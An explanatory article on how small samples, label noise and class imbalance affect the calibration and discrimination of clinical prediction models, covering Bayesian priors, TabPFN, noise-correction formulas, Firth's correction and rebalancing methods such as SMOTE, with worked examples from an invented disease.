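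Clarté and colleagues show that these Bayesian predictions are calibrated and that a suitable ridge penalty can reduce the overconfidence of ordinary logistic regression. The Bayesian guarantee holds only if the analyst knows the noise level and the distribution that generated the true coefficients, which is never quite the case in practice. Even calibrated predictions can be unstable, because another sample would give a different posterior and a different predicted risk for the same patient.

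In the pre-eclampsia simulations, the results depended heavily on the prior. With 75 women, Bayesian ridge regression had a mean slope of 1.27, while the Bayesian lasso had 0.53, hardly better than the 0.45 of the unpenalised model. Both used generic priors centred on zero, which included no medical knowledge about the nine features. A prior built from earlier studies can act like additional records if the patients in those studies resemble the new ones. If they don't, the prior shifts the predictions towards the risks of a different population, and a small new dataset cannot correct the error.

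TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables to predict the missing labels in each table from its labelled rows. This training makes the network approximate a Bayesian average, with the synthetic tables as the prior. For a real problem, a user supplies the labelled records and a new patient's features, and the network returns a probability without fitting new coefficients. The user doesn't have to estimate a penalty from the small sample, which removes one source of instability.

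The theoretical argument for good calibration is therefore the same as for other Bayesian methods, and it has the same weakness. If the approximation is accurate, the predicted probabilities should be calibrated on average over tables like the synthetic ones. But a particular hospital's 75 patients may follow patterns that are rare in those tables, in which case calibration is not guaranteed. The hospital would have to compare the predicted probabilities with outcomes in further patients, because 75 records are too few both to supply the model and to check its calibration precisely.

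## Label noise and why it costs more when examples are few

Small samples make predictions unstable and too extreme even when every outcome is recorded correctly. In practice some are recorded incorrectly, because a doctor misreads a scan, a clerk enters the wrong code or a program misclassifies a radiology report. Roughly 5% of the labels in real-world datasets are incorrect, according to empirical work cited by Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*.

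The damage depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys the main kinds of noise, including these:

- **Random noise**, also known as symmetric noise. Every label has the same chance η of being wrong, whatever the patient's features and true state.
- **Class-dependent noise.** The error rate differs between the sick and the healthy. Doctors might miss 20% of the cases of a mild disease but almost never diagnose it in a healthy person.
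- **Input-dependent noise.** The error rate varies with the features. A scan that looks halfway between two diagnoses is harder to label than a typical one.

### What flipped labels do to predicted probabilities

Under random noise, a patient with a true risk p can receive a positive label in two ways. The patient may be sick and correctly labelled, which has probability p(1 − η), or healthy and wrongly labelled, which has probability (1 − p)η. The probability of a positive label is the sum,

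q = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½), so noise shrinks every probability's distance from 50% by the same proportion.

Suppose 1% of the labels for the invented disease are wrong. A model that matches the recorded labels perfectly gives carriers of the blood marker a risk of 11.8% instead of 11%, and everyone else 2.0% instead of 1%. The order of the patients is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.73. But against the true outcomes, the calibration intercept is −0.41 and the slope is 1.33, which means the predictions are too close together. Small samples usually make them too far apart. More records with the same error rate would bring the model closer to the wrong probabilities.

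Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that a model which learns the probabilities of the noisy labels is not calibrated to the true ones. They also show that the formula for q holds when η varies with the features, provided that at each input errors are equally likely in both directions and their rate is below 50%. Such errors don't change which class is more probable, so an accuracy test can miss the miscalibration. In one of their examples, a small neural network trained with 20% of its labels flipped was 98.4% accurate on correctly labelled test data, compared with 99.2% for a network trained on clean labels, but its predicted probabilities were clearly less certain.

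But medical decisions rarely use a threshold of 50%. With a labelling error rate of 10%, the model would predict a risk of 18.8% for marker carriers. Doctors who treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would then treat all the carriers, although the carriers' true risk is 11%. If the error rate varies between patients, even their ranking by risk can change. A patient with a true risk of 10% and no chance of a labelling error keeps a predicted risk of 10%, while one with a true risk of 5% and an error rate of 10% gets a predicted risk of 14%.

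For class-dependent noise, let α be the share of healthy people labelled sick and β the share of sick people labelled healthy. The same reasoning gives

q = α + (1 − α − β)p.

If doctors miss 20% of the sick and make no other errors, this reduces to q = 0.8p, and every predicted risk is a fifth too low. A patient with a true risk of 60% gets 48%, which can also change a decision made at a 50% threshold. Patients are still ranked correctly. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* describes a similar pattern in Dutch records. Calibration changed substantially, but discrimination hardly changed, when the researchers varied how they defined a first cardiovascular event (for example, by relying only on general practitioners' diagnosis codes) or how they handled missing values.

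### The cost of undoing the flips

An analyst who knows the rate of random noise can reverse the formula. If a share q̂ of a group has positive labels, the estimate of the true risk is

p̂ = (q̂ − η) / (1 − 2η).

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) measures calibration without any clean labels by using the general version of this correction, which allows different error rates for the two classes. The correction removes the bias but increases the random error. Dividing by 1 − 2η multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 when η is 0.2 and 25 when η is 0.4. For a group with a true risk of 50%, 500 records with 20% of their labels flipped therefore give an estimate only as precise as 180 correctly labeled records would, and 500 records with 40% flipped give one only as precise as 20 would.

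In a small sample, the corrected estimate may not be a valid probability. The sample of 500 people from the invented population includes about 450 without the marker, whose true risk is 1%. If the error rate is 10%, about 49 of them will have positive labels, nearly all of them false. In roughly a quarter of samples, fewer than 45 will have positive labels by chance, and the corrected risk will be negative. The analyst can replace it with zero, but that doesn't recover the lost information.

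The correction also requires the error rates, which usually cannot be estimated from the labels alone. If 8.8% of marker carriers have positive labels, their true risk could be 8.8% with no errors, or 11% with a fifth of the cases missed. Zhang and colleagues give a general example in which different error rates and different populations produce the same noisy data, so collecting more of it cannot show which error rates are correct. They solve the problem by assuming a particular mathematical relation between the features of the classes. Hanada and Futami instead use repeated labels. When at least three people label every case and their errors are independent given the true label, the analyst can estimate each person's error rates from the pattern of agreement, assuming that a given labeller is right more often than wrong. This fails if the labellers tend to make the same mistakes, as they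 might with a blurred scan.

### A classical bound on the number of examples

In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird calculated how many examples are enough to learn a classification rule from randomly flipped labels. The learner has a finite set H of candidate rules and chooses the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. In the version that Diochnos proves, the rule's error rate on true labels is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is

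m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η_b)²],

where |H| is the number of rules and η_b is an upper limit on the noise rate. The result assumes that:

- the examples are independent draws from the population on which the rule will be used;
- one of the candidate rules gives the true label for every case;
- each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is no greater than η_b;
- η_b is below 50%.

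The proof uses the same contraction as before. A rule with true error rate r disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η + (1 − 2η)r. The best rule, with r = 0, still has the lowest expected disagreement, but its advantage over a rule with error ε shrinks from ε to (1 − 2η)ε. The sample must be large enough to measure every rule's disagreement rate to within half that smaller gap. Because random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the required number of examples grows with 1/(1 − 2η)².

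With 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 5% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 8,500 examples when there is almost no noise, 23,500 at a noise rate of 20% and 212,000 at 40%. These sample sizes are sufficient, but fewer examples may be enough. Laird later found a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For infinite sets of rules, a measure of the set's complexity called the VC dimension replaces ln|H|, but the dependence on noise remains.

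The bound concerns wrong classifications, so it does not guarantee calibrated probabilities. It is also of little use when the outcome is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, a rule that labels everyone healthy has an error rate of only 2%, so ε must be well below 2% to be useful. Reducing ε from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the number of examples required by 100 in the original bound and by about 10 in Laird's.

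### False positives among rare labels

The same rate of label errors does more harm when a disease is rare, because healthy people then greatly outnumber sick people. If half of 10,000 people are sick and 1% of each group is mislabeled, 4,950 positive labels are correct and 50 are wrong. If only 100 people are sick, 99 of them are correctly labeled positive, but so are 99 of the 9,900 healthy people by mistake, and half of the positive labels are wrong.

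The table shows this for several prevalences. Its last column gives the number of records needed to estimate the prevalence as precisely as with correct labels, assuming the analyst knows the error rate and corrects for it.

| True prevalence | Recorded prevalence | False share of recorded positives | Records needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 1.04 times |
| 10% | 10.8% | 8% | 1.1 times |
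| 2% | 2.96% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 1.98% | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 91% | 11 times |

The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is only 1.04 throughout the table. The rest of the increase comes from the random variation that false positives add, which is small compared with the variation in a common outcome but large compared with that in a rare one.

These figures depend on mislabeling healthy people as sick. If the only error were missing 1% of the sick, every recorded positive would be genuine at any prevalence. For a rare disease, a small error rate among healthy people can therefore do more damage than a much larger one among the sick.

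The number of records matters too. A random sample of 500 people from the invented population contains about 10 sick people and about 5 healthy people with positive labels. In a sample of 50,000, both numbers are a hundred times as large, and the analyst can correct for the false positives fairly precisely. In the smaller sample, chance can easily make the false positives as numerous as the true ones, and any pattern the false positives happen to share looks like a sign of disease.

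### Memorised labels

The model described so far learns averages over many patients. A flexible model can also fit individual labels, including wrong ones, by using details that distinguish one training case from all the others. It then gives a healthy person mislabelled as ill a risk near 100%, so noise that would otherwise pull predictions towards 50% makes some of them far too extreme.

Neural networks tend to fit wrong labels late in training. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer network whose inputs each contain a signal of the true class and some random detail. At first the network learns the signal, so it fits all the correctly labelled examples and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes. As training continues, it uses the random detail to fit many of the wrong labels, and its error rate on new cases rises to at least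 half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. The result about new cases assumes that they share random details with the training examples, but the two stages explain why stopping training early often helps.

Early stopping has limits because even a network stopped at the ideal moment has learned the probabilities of the recorded labels, not the true ones. Changing the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, doesn't solve this either. For a yes-or-no outcome, randomly flipping labels doesn't change which predictions minimise the mean absolute error, but those predictions are always 0 or 1, so the best prediction for a marker carrier with an 11% risk is 0.

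Olmin and Lindsten also found that such a loss does not prevent memorisation. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits after flipping up to half of the labels. With the usual loss, the networks fitted nearly all the training labels within 500 passes through the data, and their accuracy on clean test images fell. With mean absolute error, accuracy stayed high. But when they started from the weights of a network that had already memorised the labels, training with mean absolute error left it overfitted, with a lower training loss than in the earlier mean absolute error runs. The loss had seemed to protect against wrong labels because training got stuck before it found the solution that fits them.

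A wrong label has more influence where the model has few similar cases. If it estimates a patient's risk from the 5 most similar patients, one wrong label changes the estimate by 20 percentage points. With 500 similar patients, the change is 0.2 points.

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, give a bound for decision trees, which divide cases into groups called leaves and label each leaf by majority vote. Random noise leaves the majority unchanged with probability at least 1 − δ if the leaf has

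n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / [ρ²(1 − 2η)²]

cases, where ρ is the difference between the two classes' true shares. For a leaf that is 80% healthy and a δ of 5%, this is about 46 cases at a noise rate of 20% and 416 at 40%. The size of the whole dataset doesn't appear in the formula. In their simulations with 20,000 training cases, trees with very small leaves were not robust to noise, while leaves of at least 50 cases seemed sufficient for a noise rate of 30%.

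### When fitting an isolated example helps

It might seem to follow that a model should never fit an isolated label. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it sometimes should. He measures how far a model has memorised example i by

Pr(the model predicts yᵢ, trained with example i) − Pr(the model predicts yᵢ, trained without it),

where yᵢ is the recorded label. A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because the example was in its training data.

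Feldman considers populations with a long tail, where many small groups together make up a substantial share of cases. A dataset of n examples will contain many groups represented by a single case. Some of these groups are so rare that they will hardly ever appear again, but others make up about 1/n of the population, so fitting their one example improves predictions for future members. A single example isn't enough to determine which kind of group it came from. A model that ignores all such examples therefore loses accuracy on the groups that do recur, while fitting an example from a group that never recurs barely reduces accuracy.

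Failing to fit rare examples can greatly increase a model's error. Feldman considers 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the nth most common group is 1/n as common as the first. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

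This reasoning extends to noisy data if the recorded label is still the most likely to be correct. Fitting the example helps less when that label is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. When a group has many examples, the model can learn the correct label from the others, so memorising a wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

A rare disease can fail to meet this condition. If 1% of patients have the disease and 1% of labels are wrong, an isolated positive label is as likely to be false as true, so there is no reason to fit it unless the patient's features provide more evidence. Feldman also counts wrong classifications rather than errors in predicted probabilities, so even when one example justifies predicting a class, it does not justify a probability close to 100%.

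### Why large datasets tolerate some noise but not all

Practitioners often argue that label noise is unimportant in large datasets, and there is good evidence for this when the noise is random. Ghosh and colleagues trained a decision tree on simulated data, using 30,000 points in a two-by-two checkerboard pattern. With 40% of the training labels flipped, the tree's accuracy on clean test data was 99.0%, compared with 99.95% without noise. Random label noise shrinks the measured benefit of every possible split by the same factor, at least under the common Gini criterion, so with enough data the best split remains the best. In a related experiment, the tree reached 95% accuracy with 400 examples at 20% noise but needed 4,000 at 40%. This tenfold increase is close to the ninefold increase implied by the factor 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate.

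The effect of label noise also depends on the learning method. On the same checkerboard, the accuracy of a support vector machine, which separates the classes by as wide a margin as it can, fell from 99.8% to 76.4%. The general result about fewest disagreements doesn't apply to methods that minimise a different quantity.

More importantly, the objection assumes that errors are unrelated to the features. Suppose doctors miss half of the cases in one group of patients, whose true risk is 20%. The recorded risk will be 10%, so a model trained on those records would underestimate the group's risk, and more records of the same kind would not correct this. Deliberate corruption is worse. Diochnos proves that if an adversary can alter both the features and the labels of a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below ε, however many examples it has. When ε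 is 5%, that share is about 4.8%.

Even random label noise is harmless only when the decision threshold is a predicted probability of 50%. A large dataset doesn't remove the bias that noise causes in the predicted probabilities, but it makes the bias easier to correct if the analyst can find out the error rates.

### Errors in the features

Errors in the inputs have a different effect from errors in the labels. A single blood pressure reading, for example, differs randomly from the patient's usual level. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, show that such random error weakens the association between a feature and the outcome, which lowers the AUC and makes predicted risks less extreme. More data cannot restore the information lost to this error. *Latent trait or sum score* describes a simulation with poorly measured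 features in which raising the sample from 4,000 to 100,000 records hardly improved predictions.

A model can still be calibrated with imprecise features. If doctors will use single blood pressure readings, the model needs the risk of patients with a given single reading, which it can learn by training on single readings. Calibration can suffer when the quality of measurement changes between training and use, which *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* calls predictor measurement heterogeneity. A model trained on averages of several readings gives blood pressure a large coefficient, so it produces risks that are too extreme when applied to single readings, which are more spread out. A model trained on single readings and applied to averages produces risks that are too moderate. A new device that reads consistently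 high shifts all the risks in the same direction.

The harm depends on the model and the errors. *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* examined CHA2DS2-VASc, a simple score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. Many of the conditions that make up the score were wrongly recorded. These errors did not worsen its overall performance, but they may change the risk that corresponds to a particular score.

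## Class imbalance: rare in proportion or few in number

A rare outcome can cause two problems that researchers often treat as one. The minority class may be a small share of the data, or it may contain few cases in absolute terms. A dataset of 1,000 records with 10 sick patients and one of 10 million records with 100,000 sick patients both have a prevalence of 1%. The larger dataset has 10,000 times as many sick patients for a model to learn from, so the two are unlikely to produce equally poor models.

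Suppose that 55% of the sick and about 9% of the healthy carry a blood marker, as with the invented disease. Carriers then have about 12 times the odds of being sick that other people have. An estimate of this odds ratio depends on four counts: sick and healthy carriers, and sick and healthy non-carriers. The variance of its logarithm is roughly the sum of 1 divided by each count. For the small dataset, this is

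1/5.5 + 1/4.5 + 1/90 + 1/900 = 0.42.

The two terms for the sick make up 97% of the total, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 3.5 to 43. In the large dataset, every count is 10,000 times as large, and the interval runs from 12.1 to 12.4.

If the healthy group in the small dataset were ten times as large, the ratio would worsen to 990 to 1, but the variance would still fall slightly, by less than 3%. Adding just 10 sick patients instead would almost halve the variance. In this simple model, the number of sick patients determines the precision, and the ratio itself does no harm.

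### Precision depends on the number of events

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves a general version of this for logistic regression. The theorem describes a growing dataset of n records under these main conditions:

- The number of features and their true coefficients stay fixed.
- The intercept falls without limit, so the prevalence approaches zero.
- The expected number of events still grows without limit.

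If n₁ is the number of events, θ the true intercept and coefficients, and θ̂ their estimates, then

√n₁ × (θ̂ − θ) → N(0, V),

a normal distribution whose variance V doesn't depend on n. The typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, whereas the classical result for a fixed prevalence is usually stated as 1/√n. Wang checked this in a simulation with one feature, whose true coefficient was 1.

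| Records | Prevalence | Average number of events | Mean squared error of the coefficient | Error × events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.061 | 1.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 40 | 0.027 | 1.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.08% | 80 | 0.012 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016% | 160 | 0.007 | 1.08 |

From the first row to the last, the number of records grows a thousandfold and the number of events eightfold. The squared error falls only ninefold, close to the increase in events.

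An analyst can therefore discard most of the majority cases with little loss of precision. Wang proves that the loss vanishes in the limit if the remaining majority cases still greatly outnumber the events. If the two numbers are similar, the error is larger but shrinks at the same rate. In a simulation with 100,000 records and about 400 events, keeping equal numbers lost much of the precision, while keeping a tenth of the majority cases, about 25 per event, lost almost none. In the marker example, keeping 20 healthy people per sick patient raises the variance by 12%, and keeping only one nearly quadruples it. Discarding majority cases also raises the apparent prevalence, so the analyst must correct the predicted odds afterwards.

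Duplicating the events adds no information and can reduce precision. Wang shows that if each event receives a random number of extra copies, averaging λ, and the analyst reweights the data to compensate, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + λ/(1 + λ)². This factor peaks at 1.25, when λ is 1. Precision falls because some events happen to receive more copies, and so more influence, than others.

The same reasoning can save money when researchers have not yet collected the data. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, 1,042 of them at war. Researchers could measure a new feature for all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which would save about 99% of the costs that depend on the number of observations. King and Zeng advise that more than two to five non-events per event are seldom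 worth collecting. Two to five can be too few when an important feature is rare among the non-events. In the marker example, the variance with five healthy people per sick patient is still 55% higher than with all 99.

The sampling must be random within each outcome. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without liver cancer. The patients also differ from that sample in how likely they are to seek care and in their access to specialists, and those differences would appear in the model as predictors of the disease.

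### Small-sample bias and Firth's correction

Having few events also biases the estimates. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a logistic regression, gives an intercept that is too low on average when events are rare. King and Zeng approximate the bias, for a model with one feature whose coefficient is already known, as

(π̄ − 0.5) / [n × π̄ × (1 − π̄)],

where π̄ is the average risk. For a rare outcome this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. It is −0.05 for the dataset with 10 sick patients, which lowers the odds by about 5%, and −0.000005 for the one with 100,000.

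King and Zeng conclude that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. But Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016) point out in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* that the average predicted risk from maximum likelihood always equals the observed share of events in the training data. Both can be true because averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. If one sample of 1,000 contains 5 events and another contains 15, the estimated risks of 0.5% and 1.5% average to the correct 1%, but the average of their log-odds corresponds to a risk of 0.87%. An intercept that is too low on average is therefore no reason to raise everyone's predicted risk. The predictions do tend to be too extreme, as in other small samples.

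Firth's correction, a popular remedy for biased coefficients, adds a penalty to the likelihood. It removes most of the small-sample bias in the coefficients and gives finite estimates even when the features separate the classes perfectly. Statistical Horizons' *logistic regression for rare events* suggests that there may be a case for always using penalised likelihood, whatever the sample size. One argument against this, from Puhr and colleagues, is that the correction pulls the average predicted risk towards 50%.

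Their simplest example has 100 people without a risk factor, 5 of whom have the outcome, and 5 people with the risk factor, 1 of whom has the outcome. Maximum likelihood gives risks of 5% and 20%. With a single yes-or-no feature, Firth's correction is equivalent to adding half a person to each of the four counts, which changes the risks to 5.5/101, or 5.4%, and 1.5/6, or 25%. The average predicted risk rises from 5.7% to 6.4% because half of the added people have the outcome.

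For k events, N records and p features, the average predicted risk is very roughly

(k + (p + 1)/2) / (N + p + 1).

With 10 features, this is 1.5% instead of 1% for the dataset with 10 sick patients, but the difference is negligible with 100,000 sick patients. In simulations by Puhr and colleagues, also with 10 features, the bias closely follows the number of events.

| Records | Prevalence | Expected events | Overestimate of average risk with Firth's correction |
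|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 25 | 18.2% |
| 1,400 | 2% | 28 | 18.5% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 17.9% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 8.6% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 3.1% |

The first three rows differ fivefold in prevalence but have similar numbers of events and almost the same bias.

Puhr and colleagues propose two modifications of Firth's correction. FLIC keeps Firth's coefficients and re-estimates only the intercept, so that the average prediction matches the observed share of events. FLAC treats the correction as added pseudo-records and includes an extra feature that distinguishes them from the real ones, which also restores the average. With 3,000 records, a prevalence of 1% and the strongest simulated effects, the mean calibration slope was 0.85 for maximum likelihood, 0.78 for Firth's correction, 0.88 for FLIC and 0.97 for FLAC. Ridge regression had the smallest errors in individual predictions in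 nearly every scenario, but its predicted risks were too close to the average.

King and Zeng also recommended averaging each prediction over the uncertainty in the corrected coefficients. Puhr and colleagues show that King and Zeng's approximation of this average exactly doubles the bias in the average predicted risk. In data on 440 heart operations with 16 complications, Firth's correction overestimated the average risk by 15%, and King and Zeng's method overestimated it by 30%.

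The bias also matters when a dataset is too large for one computer. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, show that dividing the records at random can leave each computer with so few events that its estimates are biased, and averaging the estimates doesn't remove a bias they share. They recommend copying all the events to every computer, dividing only the majority cases and reweighting them. In the limit, the averaged estimate is then as precise as a single fit to all the data.

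### When the ratio matters too

The results so far concern models with few features relative to the number of records. A model with many features can often separate the two classes perfectly in the training data, and the class ratio itself can then be harmful.

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses this case with simulated classes. Features follow a normal distribution centred at μ in the minority class and at −μ in the majority class, and the number of records n and the number of features d grow in proportion. The model gives each record a score, a weighted sum of its features plus an intercept β₀, and predicts the minority class when the score is positive. It uses the boundary that separates the training data with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training record. Unpenalised logistic regression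 approaches the same boundary if training continues long enough.

Overfitting then affects the minority more, for the following reasons.

1. In new data, the scores of each class follow a normal distribution. The average is ρ‖μ‖ + β₀ for the minority and −ρ‖μ‖ + β₀ for the majority, where ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fitted direction matches the true one.
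2. In the training data, the model uses chance patterns to push every case that would be misclassified, or too close to the boundary, out to the edge of the margin. Training accuracy is therefore 100%.
3. The amount of pushing is limited. Its average square over all training cases cannot exceed (1 − ρ²) × d/n, so more features per record allow more of it.
4. Pushing a minority case a long way adds little to this average, because there are few such cases. The widest margin therefore comes from placing the boundary close to the minority class, which makes β₀ negative.
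5. New cases receive no push. Many new minority cases fall on the wrong side of the boundary, while most majority cases are far from it.

The error rates for new cases are Φ(−ρ‖μ‖ − β₀) in the minority and Φ(−ρ‖μ‖ + β₀) in the majority, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For example, if ρ‖μ‖ were 1 and β₀ were −0.5, the model would misclassify 31% of the minority and 7% of the majority.

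Lyu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulation of 10,000 records, 4,000 features and a minority share of 15%. The model placed more than half of the roughly 1,500 minority training cases at the edge of the margin. That many cases would be plenty for a model with a few features. They found the same pattern of scores in real data on cells, photographs and film reviews.

This analysis doesn't separate the class ratio from the number of minority cases, because at a fixed number of records a smaller minority share also means fewer minority cases. Mor and Carmon (2025) separate the two in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, where the number of records stays fixed while the number of features grows without limit, and each class has its own average. With two classes and no intercept, the widest-margin direction is approximately the sum of the minority's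 feature vectors minus the sum of the majority's.

Each feature vector consists of its class's average plus random noise. With N₁ minority and N₀ majority cases, the minority's signal in the fitted direction grows in proportion to N₁. The noise comes from all the training cases and grows with √(N₁ + N₀). Mor and Carmon's formula for the minority error rate can be written as

Φ(−s × N₁ / √(N₁ + N₀)),

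where s is the strength of the minority's signal. The table gives the result for s = 1.

| Minority cases | Majority cases | Ratio | Minority error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 90 | 9 to 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 990 | 99 to 1 | 38% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99 to 1 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 99 to 1 | 0.08% |

Both the class ratio and the number of minority cases matter here. In the first three rows, the number of minority cases is constant, and extra majority cases make the model worse by adding noise. In the last three, the ratio is constant, and the error almost disappears as the number of minority cases grows. The formula requires far more features than records, so the last row describes an extremely large model.

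In this limit, the usual intercept shifts predictions so far towards the majority class that the model misclassifies almost every new minority case.

### Margin rebalancing and logit adjustment

Giving minority cases more weight during training, an obvious remedy, has little effect on a model that can separate the data. Training continues until the model fits every case almost perfectly, and the weights don't change the widest-margin boundary. Discarding majority cases does help, because it removes their noise. In the table, cutting 990 majority cases to 10 reduces the minority error rate from 38% to 1.3%.

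Margin rebalancing keeps all the data but requires minority training cases to lie τ times as far from the boundary as majority cases. Lyu and colleagues prove that in their model this changes only the intercept, so the boundary moves towards the majority class without turning. The best τ makes the two classes' error rates equal, and it grows roughly in proportion to 1/√π when the minority share π is small.

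Without an intercept, rebalancing instead changes how much each class contributes to the fitted direction, a method Mor and Carmon call margin adjustment. With the best margins and s = 1, their formula gives an error rate of about 0.08% for 10 minority and 990 majority cases, compared with 1.3% after discarding 980 majority cases. They find that discarding data never helps once the margins are well chosen.

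Logit adjustment trains the model as usual, then subtracts a constant from each class's score, with a larger constant for larger classes. Mor and Carmon show that if both classes have equally strong signals, the best logit adjustment is at least as good as the best margin adjustment. This is probably because the model learns the majority's pattern from its many cases and can then recognise a minority case by the absence of that pattern. If the minority has the stronger signal, as a disease with distinctive signs might, margin adjustment with an intercept is usually better.

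Their recommended settings worked well for a non-linear kernel classifier trained on photographs with 5 to 500 examples per class. When they fine-tuned a whole neural network on ten classes, their setting for logit adjustment was slightly better than the standard one, but it was worse in the two tests with fewer classes.

Shifting the boundary cannot help if the model has learned too little about the minority. Lyu and colleagues also study datasets in which the minority share shrinks while the signal, the records and the features all grow. Their conditions amount to comparing the signal with d/n₁, the number of features per minority case:

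- If d/n₁ is far below ‖μ‖², ordinary training classifies nearly all new cases in both classes correctly.
- If d/n₁ is between ‖μ‖² and ‖μ‖⁴, ordinary training misclassifies nearly every minority case, but suitable rebalancing makes both error rates approach zero.
- If d/n₁ is far above ‖μ‖⁴, the average of the two error rates is at least about 50% whatever the value of τ, no better than guessing.

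The number of majority cases doesn't appear in these thresholds. Whether rebalancing can work depends on the number of minority cases relative to the number of features and the strength of the signal.

These methods aim to reduce classification errors, but they can distort the predicted probabilities. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, calibration worsened as the classes became less balanced, with increasingly inflated probabilities for the minority class. They prove that the Brier score also worsens with imbalance and improves with more records per feature, but they show the link between imbalance and calibration error only in simulations.

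These results all apply after optimal rebalancing, which sets the intercept to zero as if the classes were equally common. A new case with a score of zero then gets a predicted probability of 50%, but if the minority share is 10%, only 10% of such cases belong to the minority. Much of the miscalibration may therefore come from the rebalancing, and correcting the odds for the true prevalence would remove that part. Overfitting also contributes, because a logistic regression that can separate the classes gives extreme probabilities.

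### Why the results are compatible

Wang's theorem and the high-dimensional results make different assumptions about the number of features. Wang keeps that number fixed as events accumulate, so each coefficient averages over many cases and the noise in the majority cancels out. Extra majority cases then help a little or make no difference. Mor and Carmon keep the number of records fixed as the number of features grows, so the noise of every training case remains in the fitted boundary and extra majority cases add more noise.

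Lyu and colleagues study the intermediate case, in which the numbers of records and features grow together. They find that when there are too many records for the model to separate the classes, overfitting still distorts the training scores, but less severely, and the distortion fades as the number of records per feature increases.

Wang's theorem easily applies to a logistic regression with 20 features and 10 million records, 100,000 of them positive, so the 99-to-1 ratio needs no remedy. With 1,000 records, 10 of them positive, and 5,000 gene measurements per patient, the model can separate the classes, so both the ratio and the small number of positives can do harm. Moving the decision boundary may correct for the ratio, but only more positive cases or outside knowledge can make up for having just 10. A large neural network may fit even the 10 million records perfectly, and the ratio could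 then do harm despite the 100,000 positives.

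## What rebalancing the classes does to predicted probabilities

Class imbalance does little harm when a model has few features and plenty of minority cases, but many analysts balance the classes anyway, usually in one of four ways. Suppose the data are 10,000 people from the invented population, 200 of whom are sick.

- **Random undersampling** discards healthy people at random until 200 remain.
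- **Random oversampling** draws from the sick repeatedly until they too number 9,800, so each appears about 49 times.
- **SMOTE**, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, adds 9,600 artificial sick people. It takes a sick person with features xᵢ and one of that person's nearest sick neighbours, xⱼ, usually from among five. The new person has the features xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the two are aged 60 and 70 and λ is 0.3, the new person is 63.
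- **Class weights** leave the data unchanged but count each sick person 49 times as heavily as each healthy one during training.

SMOTE is the best known of the four. More than 34,000 works cite the 2002 paper that introduced it, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026).

### The argument for balancing

When few people are sick, a model can achieve high accuracy by classifying everyone as healthy. Proponents of rebalancing infer that a model trained on such data is biased towards the majority class, and that analysts should balance the data to remove the bias.

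Accuracy can be misleading when classes are imbalanced. On the mammography data that motivated SMOTE, a decision tree was about 97% accurate, while calling every case negative would have been 97.68% accurate. This is a reason to stop judging models by accuracy, but it doesn't show that there is a problem with the data.

Low sensitivity (the share of sick people a model flags) does not show bias in a model that estimates probabilities well. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated data in which 1% of people had the outcome. With a threshold of 50%, logistic regression had a median sensitivity of 0% and a median specificity (the share of healthy people it does not flag) of 100%. Hardly anyone in such a population has a true risk above 50%, so a correct model would also flag almost nobody. Low sensitivity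 is stronger evidence of bias in models with enough features to separate the classes perfectly, because these models do place the boundary too close to the minority class.

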